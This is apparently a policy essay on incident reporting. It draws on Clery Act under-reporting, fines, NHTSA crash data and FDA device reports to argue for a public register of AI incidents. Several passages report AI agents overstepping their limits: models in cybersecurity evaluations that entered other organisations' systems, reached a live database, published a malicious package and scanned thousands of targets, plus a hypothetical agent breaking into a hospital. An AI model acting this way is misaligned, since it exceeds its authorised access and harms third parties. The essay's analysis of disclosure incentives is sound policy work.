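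Warnings should wait for confirmation because most alarms are false or repeat something already known. Between July and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If it had issued a warning for each of those reports, users would have learned to ignore it. The rule should also set a deadline for investigating credible reports, so that a company can't put off confirmation indefinitely.

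The company would publish the details after the fix, or 90 days after confirming the danger if there was still no fix. An authority could allow longer, but only in writing and for a stated reason. The 90-day limit is a judgement based on the 71 days that PHP needed with people working on the problem full time. It would not have allowed the months of indecision before that work began, which is a good reason to have a limit.

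Sometimes even a bare notice would do more harm than good. If nobody was exploiting a weakness and users had no way to protect themselves, the company could withhold the notice until the fix was ready, provided it told the authority within 24 hours. It would lose that permission at the first sign of an attack. In the PHP case, a notice issued when the 17 October attempt was discovered could have told site owners when to expect the fix and advised them to have staff ready or consider going offline. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the PHP project announced another set of critical updates ahead of their release in November, though the flaw in that case was already public.

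If an AI agent broke into a hospital through an unknown flaw in a file-sharing program, the developer would stop the agent and give the hospital its logs that day. It would also privately tell the program's maker about the flaw. Other hospitals using the program would get a short notice advising them to block outside access to it until a fix arrived. Everyone else could read how the break-in worked after the hospitals had installed the fix.

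## How far colleges under-report, and why fines have not stopped it

Colleges decide which crime reports to count and publish the totals under their own names, so they have the means and a motive to leave some out. The best evidence of whether they do comes from comparing the figures they publish while federal officials are checking with those they publish at other times.

### The same colleges with and without auditors

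In *Concealing Campus Sexual Assault* (2015), Corey Rayburn Yung, a law professor at the University of Kansas, compared audited colleges' reported rates of sexual assault before, during and after their audits. He started with 269 institutions that had at least 10,000 students, because many smaller ones reported no sexual assaults and would have given him little to compare. The Department of Education audited 31 of the 269 for Clery violations between 2001 and 2012. An audit begins with a visit of a few days but can stay open for a year or more, according to Pacific Standard's *University Assault Audits Don’t Tell the Full Story*, so it may still be under way when the college compiles its next annual figures.

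If a college reports more assaults during an audit and fewer afterward, it has probably changed how carefully it counts, because an audit shouldn't change how often students are assaulted.

Reported sexual assaults rose by about 44% on average during audits, then fell to a level statistically indistinguishable from the one before. PreventConnect's *Clery reporting and prevention?* (2015), which reprints Yung's abstract, puts the rise in burglary, robbery and aggravated assault at about 10%, small enough to be due to chance. Police figures for the surrounding areas showed no similar rise in sexual assaults. In the American Psychological Association's press release, *Many universities undercount sexual assaults on campus, research finds* (2015), Yung said that fined colleges seemed to behave no differently from those that had escaped a fine or been cleared.

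The 44% increase during audits implies that colleges normally left out about 31% of the reports they counted under scrutiny. If a college normally publishes 100 assaults and counts 144 during an audit, it normally leaves out 44 of the 144. People often misread the 44% as the share left out, and the University of Kansas headed its own announcement *Professor: Universities underreporting sexual assault by as much as 44 percent*. The 31% doesn't include assaults that victims never reported to anyone, and it may be too low even for reported ones, since colleges could have missed some during the audits too.

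Sexual assault may be easier to leave out than burglary because it often comes down to two conflicting accounts. Yung suggested that staff might dismiss reports for lack of evidence, which the Clery Act doesn't allow, or because they overestimate how common false reports are. He also pointed out that the people who compile the figures may want to protect their careers and their college's reputation. AI companies would face similar temptations with any category that calls for judgement. A developer could more easily persuade itself that a model's deception was harmless than explain away a break-in that left traces on somebody else's computer.

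### How far to trust the 44%

Most of the audits followed local complaints about how a college had handled sexual assault or another violent crime. Some coincided with FBI checks on local police, and only a few colleges were chosen at random. The 31 colleges therefore probably include a disproportionate number that report poorly, so the 31% can't simply be applied to the other 238 institutions, let alone to small colleges.

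Complaints also create a timing problem, because they can trigger an audit in an unusually bad year. Suppose a college that normally receives seven reports a year receives ten, someone complains, and the Department opens an audit. If the number returns to seven the next year, reports would have risen 43% during the audit and fallen afterwards, even if the college had counted honestly throughout. The police figures don't rule this out, because a cluster of assaults in one residence hall might not noticeably change a city's totals.

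Another possibility is that students report more assaults when they hear about an audit. Yung thought this unlikely because audits attracted so little attention. He found just 17 reports about them from before 2009 in the news database Lexis-Nexis. That is good evidence about national news, but students at an audited college could have heard about the audit through a student newspaper or a campus protest.

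Pennsylvania State University is an exception. Its reported rate of sexual assault rose 14-fold during the investigation that followed revelations that Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach, had sexually abused boys. The case was widely known on campus, and some of the increase could have come from much older crimes, since colleges count crimes in the year they are reported. One jump of that size can raise the average across 31 colleges. Some of the 31 showed no rise, so 44% is a poor estimate of how much any particular college left out.

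These objections weaken the exact figure more than the general conclusion. Rochford and colleagues' comparison with Title IX records, which didn't depend on audits, also pointed to a considerable undercount. The finding about fines is less secure, because only some of the 31 colleges paid one, and a modest improvement in such a small group could easily have gone unnoticed.

Yung's study is also getting old. Colleges reported 3,600 sex offences in 2010 and nearly 9,300 in 2015, according to the Office for Victims of Crime (2018), part of the US Justice Department. The office could not tell whether more offences were happening, students were reporting more of them, or both. Some colleges may also have become better at counting. But Rochford and colleagues' data run to 2020, so under-reporting evidently continued after Yung's study.

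### Campuses that report no rapes

A more widely quoted figure comes from the American Association of University Women, an advocacy group for women's education. Its *89 Percent of Colleges Reported Zero Incidents of Rape in 2015* (2017) analysed the federal data for about 11,000 campuses. The association argued that the zeros were incomplete, since many studies have found that around 20% of women experience attempted or completed sexual assault while at college.

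Much of that gap exists because, as the ten-university survey showed, most victims never contact a support programme or reporting office, and many assaults happen outside Clery geography. Colleges aren't being dishonest or under-reporting when they leave these assaults out.

Many campuses are also tiny. If the 9,300 sex offences of 2015, which include fondling as well as rape, had been spread randomly over 11,000 campuses, the average would have been less than one per campus, and about 43% of campuses would have had none. But reports cluster at large residential universities, which leaves many more campuses with none.

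Lehigh reported two rapes a year among roughly 9,000 students and staff. At that rate, a college with 250 people would report one about every 18 years, so a zero would be unremarkable. A university with 20,000 people would average four or five a year and report none in only about one year in 80. The association also found that 73% of main campuses with at least 250 students reported no rapes. That is a better figure to quote than the 89%, though it still mixes small commuter colleges with large universities.

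Some zeros were missing reports. The association's earlier analysis found that 91% of colleges reported no rapes in 2014. A spokesperson later confirmed to The Durango Herald that some colleges had probably missed the October deadline, and that the analysis had counted them as zeros. Late filing probably explains less of the 2015 figure, because the association published it about seven months after the deadline. A register of AI incidents could avoid this problem by marking missing reports as "not filed".

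What the zeros can't do is show how many reports colleges left out. For that, somebody has to open the files.

### How a review begins and what it can cost

The U.S. Department of Education's Office of Federal Student Aid enforces the Clery Act. According to an archived Department page, a review may begin with a complaint, worrying news coverage or a serious failing found by the college's independent auditor. The Department also selects some colleges for review, sometimes to coincide with FBI checks on police data.

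The U.S. Department of Education then asks the college for extensive records. When it opened a review of the University of California, Berkeley, in November 2025, it gave the university 30 days to hand over its crime logs, police call logs, maps and warnings. It also wanted an "audit trail" listing every incident behind three years of published statistics. The Department normally sends the college a preliminary report, considers its response and issues a final determination before deciding whether to impose a fine. The college can appeal a fine, and according to Inside Higher Ed, appeals can take years, as Virginia Tech's did.

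The maximum fine applies to each violation. In October 2012 it rose from $27,500 to $35,000 for later violations, according to Security Magazine's *Clery Act Fines Increased to $35K Per Violation* (2012). The U.S. Department of Education's *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* (2025) raised it to $71,545, effective 21 January 2025. The maximum would normally have risen again in 2026, but a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the inflation figure needed to calculate the increase. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, therefore told federal agencies to keep the 2025 amounts.

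Each violation can bring its own fine, so the totals can be large. Michigan State University agreed to pay $4.5 million in 2019, after Larry Nassar, a doctor in its athletics department, sexually abused patients for years. The Department found that the university had left his crimes out of its statistics (Lowery, 2025, *Jeanne Clery Campus Safety Act*). It also found that the university had failed to warn students and had largely failed to identify its campus security authorities.

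The largest Clery fine is the $14 million that Liberty University in Virginia agreed to pay in 2024, down from a preliminary $37.5 million. It was about 200 times that year's maximum fine for a single violation. Liberty also agreed to spend $2 million on compliance over two years. The Department had found that Liberty drew its Clery geography wrongly, collected reports badly, misclassified crimes, kept an incomplete log and didn't retain the required records.

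Most penalties have been much smaller. In 2017 the Department fined ten institutions an average of $80,000 each, according to General Counsel News' *White Paper*. Berkeley's 2020 settlement of $2.4 million covered 1,125 misclassified crimes as well as inadequate crime logs. That comes to about $2,100 per misclassified crime, a small fraction of the maximum.

The Department can also limit, suspend or end a college's access to federal student aid, as the Congressional Research Service explains. This is a much bigger threat than a fine, because many colleges could not survive without the tuition that this aid pays for. But cutting a college off would also punish its students, including those whose assaults it had failed to count, and the Department doesn't appear to have ever done this over Clery violations alone. The threat probably makes colleges take a review seriously once one has begun,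 but it has less effect on a college that never expects to be reviewed.

### Whether the Department can still check

Federal law requires the Department of Education to review colleges systematically, under a programme designed to include all of them. Its Clery reviews have never come close to covering every college. The University of Kansas counted 54 Clery audits nationwide between 2001 and early 2015, or about four a year.

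In March 2025 the Department began cutting its workforce by nearly half, and in July the Supreme Court allowed the layoffs to go ahead, according to the American Council on Education's *As Education Department Shrinks, Colleges Face Rising Uncertainty* (2025). NACCOP, the professional association for Clery compliance officers, reported in *Is the Clery Act on Life Support?* (2025) that the specialist Clery team had apparently survived, but that the cuts had affected some regional offices that carry out reviews. NAICU, an association of private colleges, doubted in its *Washington Update* that the remaining staff could complete reviews on time.

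The U.S. Department of Education can evidently still open reviews. It began the Berkeley review after a violent protest, and it announced another at Brown University in December 2025 after a gunman killed two students there. Both events were national news. The Department gets no such prompt when a college leaves three rapes out of its crime table.

There is much less evidence that the Department finishes its reviews. Javitt (2026), in *Lehigh’s Clery Act investigation remains open after six years*, found that the most recent Clery investigation on the Federal Student Aid website was still Liberty's, which ended in 2024. Lehigh has been under review since June 2020, though the Clery Center considers two to four years common. Lehigh's police chief said the Department last contacted it in spring 2024 and had never sent a preliminary report.

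Delay matters because the government has only five years to impose a Clery fine. S. Daniel Carter, a consultant on the Act, told Javitt that the Department could no longer impose civil penalties for the violations that prompted Lehigh's review. Whether or not Lehigh did anything wrong, a college that had concealed crimes could escape a fine because officials took too long.

On 1 December 2026, more than 20 Democratic senators asked the Education Department's inspector general to examine the fall in civil rights investigations. *Senators Demand Investigation Into Trump Administration's Diminished Oversight of Campus Sexual Assaults* (Cohen and Smith Richards, 2026) reports that the department's Office for Civil Rights had received more than 200 new complaints about schools' handling of sexual violence since January 2025 and investigated only 29. The office enforces Title IX, not the Clery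 Act, but its investigations can also uncover reports that a college has mishandled. Fewer investigations therefore probably mean fewer chances to catch an undercount.

### When hiding an incident pays

A simple inequality shows why the fines have had so little effect. Let *B* be what a college gains by hiding a report, *p* the chance that officials catch it, and *F* the fine. If the college cares only about money, hiding the report pays when

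*B* > *p* × *F*

Yung's figures give a rough upper limit for *p*. The Department audited 31 of the 269 large institutions over 12 years, so each had about a 31/(269 × 12) chance of an audit in any year, or just under 1%. The chance of being caught would be lower, because auditors can miss things. The maximum fine was $27,500 for most of that period, so the expected fine for a hidden report was at most about $264 in a given year.

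That slightly understates the risk, because auditors look back over several years. The Department asked Brown for records of crimes from 2021 to 2024. If the Department can fine a college for up to five years after it hides a report, the chance of an audit in that time is nearly 5% and the expected fine rises to about $1,300. The risk is also higher when a victim who reported a rape is angry enough to complain, since complaints start many audits.

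Even $1,300 is very little compared with the tuition at stake. If one more rape in the published table persuaded a single applicant to go elsewhere, the college could lose many thousands of dollars. A college that expected even a small loss of applicants would therefore save money by hiding the report.

Presumably few colleges do this calculation before filing their figures, and many undercounts come from carelessness. But the same inequality applies to neglect if *B* is the money a college saves by not training its hall advisers or not following up on missing reports. A college that spends nothing on finding incidents will miss many of them, even if nobody tries to hide any.

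The inequality also suggests why a fine might not change a college's behaviour for long: after paying it, the college may reasonably expect years to pass before the next audit. Yung recommended more frequent audits, higher fines and probation for colleges that broke the rules. A bill before Congress at the time would have raised the maximum fine to $150,000. With a 1% chance of an audit, the expected fine would have risen to only about $1,500 a year.

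A college caught hiding reports can lose more than the fine. Eastern Michigan's president lost his job, and a university exposed for hiding rapes can face lawsuits and years of bad publicity. If *L* stands for these other losses, a college gains from hiding a report only when *B* is greater than *p* × (*F* + *L*). For a well-known university, *L* may be much larger than any Clery fine. But *L* is also multiplied by *p*, so a college that doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to worry about it.

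### Fines in the AI laws

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is, including for failing to report a critical safety incident. Only the state's attorney general can seek these fines, and only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller ones must also report such incidents. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

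These limits are much higher than Clery's, but so are the sums at stake. Suppose a frontier developer knows one of its agents has broken into a hospital's network, and expects to lose a $20 million contract if customers find out. Even if the state were certain to catch it, a $1 million fine would leave the developer $19 million better off for hiding the incident. The fine alone could deter it only if *p* were at least 20, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

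The European Union's AI Act sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, including for failing to report serious incidents as Article 55 requires.

For high-risk systems, the link between reporting and fines is less direct. The Act's list of duties that carry a fine of up to 3% or €15 million omits Article 73, which contains the reporting duty. But the list includes the provider's duty to run a quality management system, which must have procedures for reporting serious incidents. National penalties may also apply, so the penalty for hiding an incident could vary between member states.

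The table gives the expected fine for one hidden incident, assuming the authority imposes the maximum. The European row is for a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 1% chance of being caught | Expected fine at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clery Act | $71,545 | $715 | About $36,000 |
| SB 53, or RAISE for a first violation | $1 million | $10,000 | $500,000 |
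| RAISE, later violations | $3 million | $30,000 | $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €600 million | €6 million | €300 million |

Only the European fine could exceed a gain of 20 million, in dollars or euros. For this company, the expected fine would outweigh the gain once the chance of being caught passed 3.3%. For smaller companies, even the European fine can be smaller than the gain. A company with a turnover of €500 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, which is less than the €20 million it would save by not reporting.

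Companies are also likely to pay less than the maximum fine. If European officials treated AI companies as gently as the Department treated Berkeley, which paid about $2,100 per crime, fines would fall far below the 3% limit. A law could set a minimum fine for deliberate concealment, so that a settlement couldn't reduce it to a minor expense.

As with colleges, a developer caught hiding an incident could lose more than the fine. If customers would withdraw $100 million of business after discovering a cover-up, the developer would risk $101 million in all, and a 20% chance of being caught would outweigh the $20 million. Low fines could therefore work if concealment were usually discovered, but an American law that relies on this needs a good way to find hidden incidents.

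The $1 million limit makes more sense for a confidential report than for a public one. A developer that tells California about an incident in confidence may lose no customers, so *B* is fairly small. If the state published the same report under the developer's name, *B* could rise to $20 million while *F* stayed the same. A legislature that made a confidential reporting system public without raising the fines would therefore give companies more reason to hide incidents.

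The penalty should depend mainly on whether the developer hid the incident. A developer that finds an incident it missed, reports it late and corrects its figures should pay much less than one that deletes the evidence. Otherwise, developers that discover old mistakes will have a reason to hide them.

### What the government can make a company publish

Each college's president signs an agreement that makes federal student aid conditional on following the Clery Act. AI developers have no comparable agreement, so the US government would probably have to order them to report incidents to a public register. Such an order could conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel people and companies to speak.

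The most relevant case is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report to the state how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and misinformation, and the state was to publish the reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that they forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects, and so had to pass the strictest constitutional test. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them.

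Keeping reports confidential doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court considered a California law that required online companies to assess the risks their products posed to children. Although the state had to keep any assessments it asked for confidential, the court found the requirement probably unconstitutional because it made companies give opinions about harm to children.

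The government has more freedom to require a company to disclose plain facts about its own products. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 ruling in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, it can generally require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information of this kind, as long as the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires manufacturers to report information about the prices of certain drugs. The state publishes much of that information.

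In November 2025, while considering an appeal, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law requiring companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks, but not one requiring them to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. This wasn't a final ruling, but it fits the distinction between requiring a company to disclose a measurement and requiring it to give its views.

A public AI register modelled on the Clery table would mostly collect facts: the date, the model version, how many computers an agent entered and how many people needed hospital treatment. Companies seem to have a fairly weak argument against publishing these, though they could still argue that the cause of an injury was in dispute. SB 53's form requires more judgement because the developer must explain why the event qualifies, and companies would have a better argument against having to publish an explanation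 like that.

The register could reduce the legal risk by having companies report the facts and the authority classify them. If a developer reported that its agent had entered a hospital's network without permission, the authority could list the event as an unauthorised entry. The classification would be the authority's, not the company's, and the company could add a note if it disagreed.

A government could also copy the student aid condition more directly by buying AI services only from companies that report to the register. This would be easier to defend in court than an order to every developer, because a company could refuse and give up the business. But a company that sold little to the government would lose almost nothing by refusing. The European Commission has a power closer to the Clery threat, because it can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from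 the EU market. This could cost a large developer far more than a fine, but it would also take the model away from every European business that depended on it, so the Commission may be as reluctant to use this power as the Department has been to cut off student aid.

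## What changes when the reporter is a competing company

Colleges compete for applicants, tuition and rankings, and some have lied to get ahead. Temple University's business school sent false figures to *U.S. News & World Report* for years while the magazine ranked its online MBA first in the country. In 2021 a jury convicted the school's former dean of fraud. AI companies have the same kind of competitive reason to hide bad news, but the pressure on them is much stronger.

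A student usually chooses a college once and stays for several years, so a bad crime table in her second year probably won't make her transfer. A business that rents an AI model can often switch to another developer's by changing a small part of its software. Colleges also recruit from different regions and charge different prices, while a handful of frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, so when one developer loses a contract, another often wins it. Most large universities are public bodies or charities without shareholders. Colleges also can't learn how to attract students from another college's crime table, but a developer might learn how to build a better model from a competitor's detailed incident report.

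### Reasons to keep quiet

Fear of losing customers is the most obvious reason for a company to stay silent, but it is a poor justification because a public register exists partly to let customers leave. A hospital choosing whose agents to let into its network has every right to know whether those agents have broken into other networks. A company can fairly object to being judged on a raw count of incidents, but that is a reason to also publish how much its agents are used, not to withhold the count.

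A fall in the share price doesn't justify withholding a report either, since anyone who buys shares before the news comes out pays too much. American securities regulators already apply this reasoning to hacking. In 2023 they adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. The rule concerns attacks on a company's own systems, so it wouldn't normally cover an AI agent that breaks into someone else's.

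Companies may also worry that published incidents will lead to stricter laws. Legislators can't write sensible laws without knowing what has gone wrong, so this isn't a legitimate reason to withhold them either. Companies also don't always oppose new rules. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a year later, after its own models had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked the state to make the law stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for such break-ins during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said the cost could give established developers a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary.

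The fear of lawsuits is partly legitimate. A company that injures someone should expect to pay for it, but if a developer reports an incident within days, before anyone knows the cause, a lawyer may present the report to a jury as an admission of fault.

The strongest case for secrecy concerns technical details that competitors could copy.

### What Anthropic kept out of METR's report

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that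 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The redactions have made those conclusions hard to check. A House of Commons committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that withholding the evidence makes METR's work difficult for others to verify and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping material from the public but not from a committee that would hold it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

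Byrne has the better argument. Members of Parliament don't train frontier models, so a confidential copy would help Anthropic's competitors only if someone leaked it. That risk grows with every copy, and it justifies restricting who reads the report and where, but not leaving legislators to rely on a summary.

A public register could borrow some of the terms of METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it remained free to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written after METR saw a private version of the report, concluded that the July models had plausibly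 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

An incident register would need far less sensitive information than METR did. The basic facts of a break-in wouldn't help a competitor train a model, but the cause might if, for example, the fault lay in an unusual training method. The company could then leave the cause out of the entry. Such secrets lose their value quickly, so the register could publish the withheld details after two years unless the company showed they were still sensitive.

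### Why silence doesn't give a company away

If customers assumed the worst about any company that kept quiet, the law might not need to require reporting. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed this argument in papers from 1981.

Suppose each company has had between 0 and 10 incidents, with every number equally likely, and can prove its figure. Customers assume that a silent company has had the average number, 5. Companies with 4 or fewer then publish, because their real figures make them look better than silence does. The remaining companies average 7.5 incidents, so those with 5, 6 or 7 publish too. The average among the rest is now 9, so companies with 8 publish. That raises the average to 9.5, so companies with 9 publish as well. Only companies with 10 have nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can infer their figure from their silence.

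The argument depends on customers knowing that every company has a figure it could publish. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it fails when silence might mean that a company has nothing to disclose. This is usually the case with serious AI incidents, because most companies won't have had one in a given month and can't easily prove that nothing happened.

If 20 of 100 AI companies know of a serious incident and all 20 hide it, a customer looking at any of the 100 sees a 20% chance that it is hiding something. That might make her a little wary, but she would be much warier of a company that had admitted an incident. So each of the 20 does better by staying quiet, while the other 80 come under some suspicion despite having nothing to hide.

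More generally, if *s* is the share of companies that know of an incident and *h* is the share of those that hide it, the chance that a silent company is hiding one is

*s* × *h* / (1 − *s* + *s* × *h*)

If 20 of 100 companies had incidents and none reported them, 20% of the silent companies would be hiding one. If 10 of the 20 reported, that share would fall to about 11%, and if 18 reported, it would fall to 2.4%. Honest reporting therefore makes any silent company seem less likely to have had an incident, which helps the few that still hide theirs.

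### An honest company and a competitor that hides

Suppose companies A and B have each had one serious incident. If only one publishes, $20 million of business moves from it to the other. Each company also saves $5 million when the other publishes, because it can fix the same fault in its own product before the fault causes trouble. The table gives each company's gain or loss in millions of dollars. Where penalties apply, a company that hides its incident expects to lose $30 million, for example from a 30% chance of being caught and losing $100 million in fines and business.

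| What the companies do | No duty to report | Both face penalties | Only A faces penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both publish | A +5, B +5 | A +5, B +5 | A +5, B +5 |
| A publishes, B hides | A −20, B +25 | A −20, B −5 | A −20, B +25 |
| A hides, B publishes | A +25, B −20 | A −5, B −20 | A −5, B −20 |
| Both hide | A 0, B 0 | A −30, B −30 | A −30, B 0 |

If the companies have no duty to report, A is $20 million better off hiding its incidents, whatever B does. If B publishes, A gets $25 million by hiding and $5 million by publishing. If B hides, A gets nothing by hiding and loses $20 million by publishing. B is in the same position, so both hide, although each would be $5 million better off if both published. A manager at A who wanted to publish for safety's sake would have to explain to the board why the company should give up $20 million and help a competitor.

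When both companies face penalties, publishing is the better choice for each. A also no longer loses customers by publishing, because B has to admit its own incident. This is the main benefit of a mandate for an honest company, and it may explain why some developers would welcome one.

If the law is enforced only against A, the result is worst for the honest company. A publishes to avoid the penalty, B keeps quiet, and the $20 million goes to B. Enforcement could easily be this uneven, since smaller frontier developers face no fines under SB 53 and a foreign company might be out of reach in practice. Even a regulator that treated everyone alike would mostly catch the companies whose incidents were easiest to find.

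The $20 million matters more than the other figures in this example. But companies don't lose customers over every incident. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Airlines compete hard, but passengers don't switch airlines because of a bird strike. Airport staff and air traffic controllers can also report the collision, so an airline would gain little by hiding it.

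### Automated cars: reports without mileage

In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order that requires competing car companies to report crashes under their own names. The order covers driverless cars, such as Waymo's robotaxis, and cars with systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake but need an attentive driver. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA publishes the reports as downloadable data files.

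The published files have large gaps because a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Tesla has routinely asked for this, while Waymo has generally let NHTSA publish its accounts. A reader can learn that a Tesla hit something at a given speed, but often not what led up to it. An AI register should require at least a short public account of every incident, because otherwise companies will tend to withhold the part that explains who was at fault.

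Companies also differ greatly in how many crashes they hear about. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Honda relied largely on customers' complaints. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems over about ten months, of which Tesla had reported 273 and Honda 90. According to press reports at the time, Tesla had about 830,000 cars with such systems on American roads and Honda about 6 million, so Tesla reported about 330 crashes per million cars and Honda 15. This 22-fold difference is not a reliable measure of how likely the cars were to crash, because the companies collected data differently and drivers may have used Tesla's systems more. NHTSA warned readers that the data were uneven and not adjusted for how far the cars had driven.

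The order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Waymo had the most crashes on the first list for driverless cars, 62 of 130, but it also had one of the largest fleets. It now publishes its mileage, so it can present a crash rate. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo had compared more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with human driving and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes. Waymo chose the comparison, so readers should treat the 82% with some care. But it can't quietly leave out crashes to improve the figure, because it must report them to NHTSA, and outside researchers can check the figure against those reports.

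Mileage also comes much closer than crashes to the situation Grossman and Milgrom described, because everyone knows that a robotaxi company has a mileage figure, and customers can reasonably be suspicious if it won't publish one. The same is true of an AI company's usage figures. A register might therefore get some companies to publish exposure figures voluntarily, but it would have to compel them to report incidents. Requiring both would be safer, since a company with a bad incident rate may accept suspicion rather than publish the figures that would confirm it.

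In 2025 NHTSA loosened the order. Companies now had five days to report a serious crash instead of one. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and they could leave out minor driverless crashes that they expected to cause no more than $1,000 of property damage. The change reduced paperwork, but a fall in reported crashes after mid-2025 could be due to the new rules. Reuters had reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to drop the reporting requirement, which Tesla opposed. Tesla had some grounds for complaint, because its better crash detection had helped put it at the top of the list of reported crashes.

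The order hasn't prevented concealment. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. The order warned of fines of up to about $115 million for a related series of violations, but Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The crash and other problems contributed to that decision, so it isn't clear how much the false report hurt the company, though losing the permits clearly hurt it far more than the fines did.

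### Medical devices: the reports nobody could see

Makers of medical devices have reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for much longer. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would probably do so if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths to the FDA, which gives officials a second source. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, naming the manufacturer but removing trade secrets and patients' details. Competing manufacturers now file well over a million reports a year, so an industry can be profitable even when its companies must report failures that are published under their names.

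Many of the reports arrive late. In a 2025 *BMJ* study of more than 4 million of them, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues found that manufacturers had filed about 71% within the required 30 days and had taken more than six months after learning of the event to file about 9%. A few companies accounted for most of the late reports. The FDA also warns readers not to use the numbers to compare devices, partly because the database doesn't record how many patients use each one, which is the same problem as the missing mileage.

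A more serious failure came from an FDA exemption that, from the late 1990s, let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-understood problems instead of a separate report on each event. Officials don't learn much from repeated reports of the same fault, but the summaries went into an internal database that doctors and patients couldn't search.

Kaiser Health News, a medical news service, revealed in March 2019 how large that database had become. For 2016, the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the internal one contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have seen fewer than 1% of the reports. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released data on more than 5 million events. It had already introduced a replacement that puts summary reports of malfunctions in the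 public database.

The manufacturers had reported these events and the regulator had kept them from the public, so heavier fines for under-reporting wouldn't have helped. A confidential channel for AI near misses could fail in the same way if companies persuaded officials to treat more and more actual harm as routine. This is another reason to publish the number of confidential reports by type. If the public table listed 84 failures of some kind and the confidential channel had received 10,000, readers would know to ask about the rest.

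### The companies that spoke up in 2026

Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had secretly broken into other organisations' systems, although this account of companies' incentives predicts that they would have kept quiet.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests two days later, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), and published the results on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how its models had entered the systems of three organisations. One model had reached a live database, another had published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets. The report urged other developers to do similar reviews.

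Anthropic could probably have kept at least some of this secret. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations didn't know anyone had entered their systems until Anthropic told them. No death or injury seems to have resulted, so SB 53 probably didn't require a report. Anthropic's disclosure is good evidence that a company may disclose an incident even when doing so is against its narrow commercial interest.

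But a competitor's disclosure had prompted the search. Before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic apparently didn't know about the break-ins, even though the evidence was in its own records. The announcement also made an admission less damaging, because customers had already learned that the problem wasn't unique to one company. Anthropic could hardly avoid telling the victims if it wanted them to secure their systems, and any of them could then have gone to the press. Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, could also have leaked the news.

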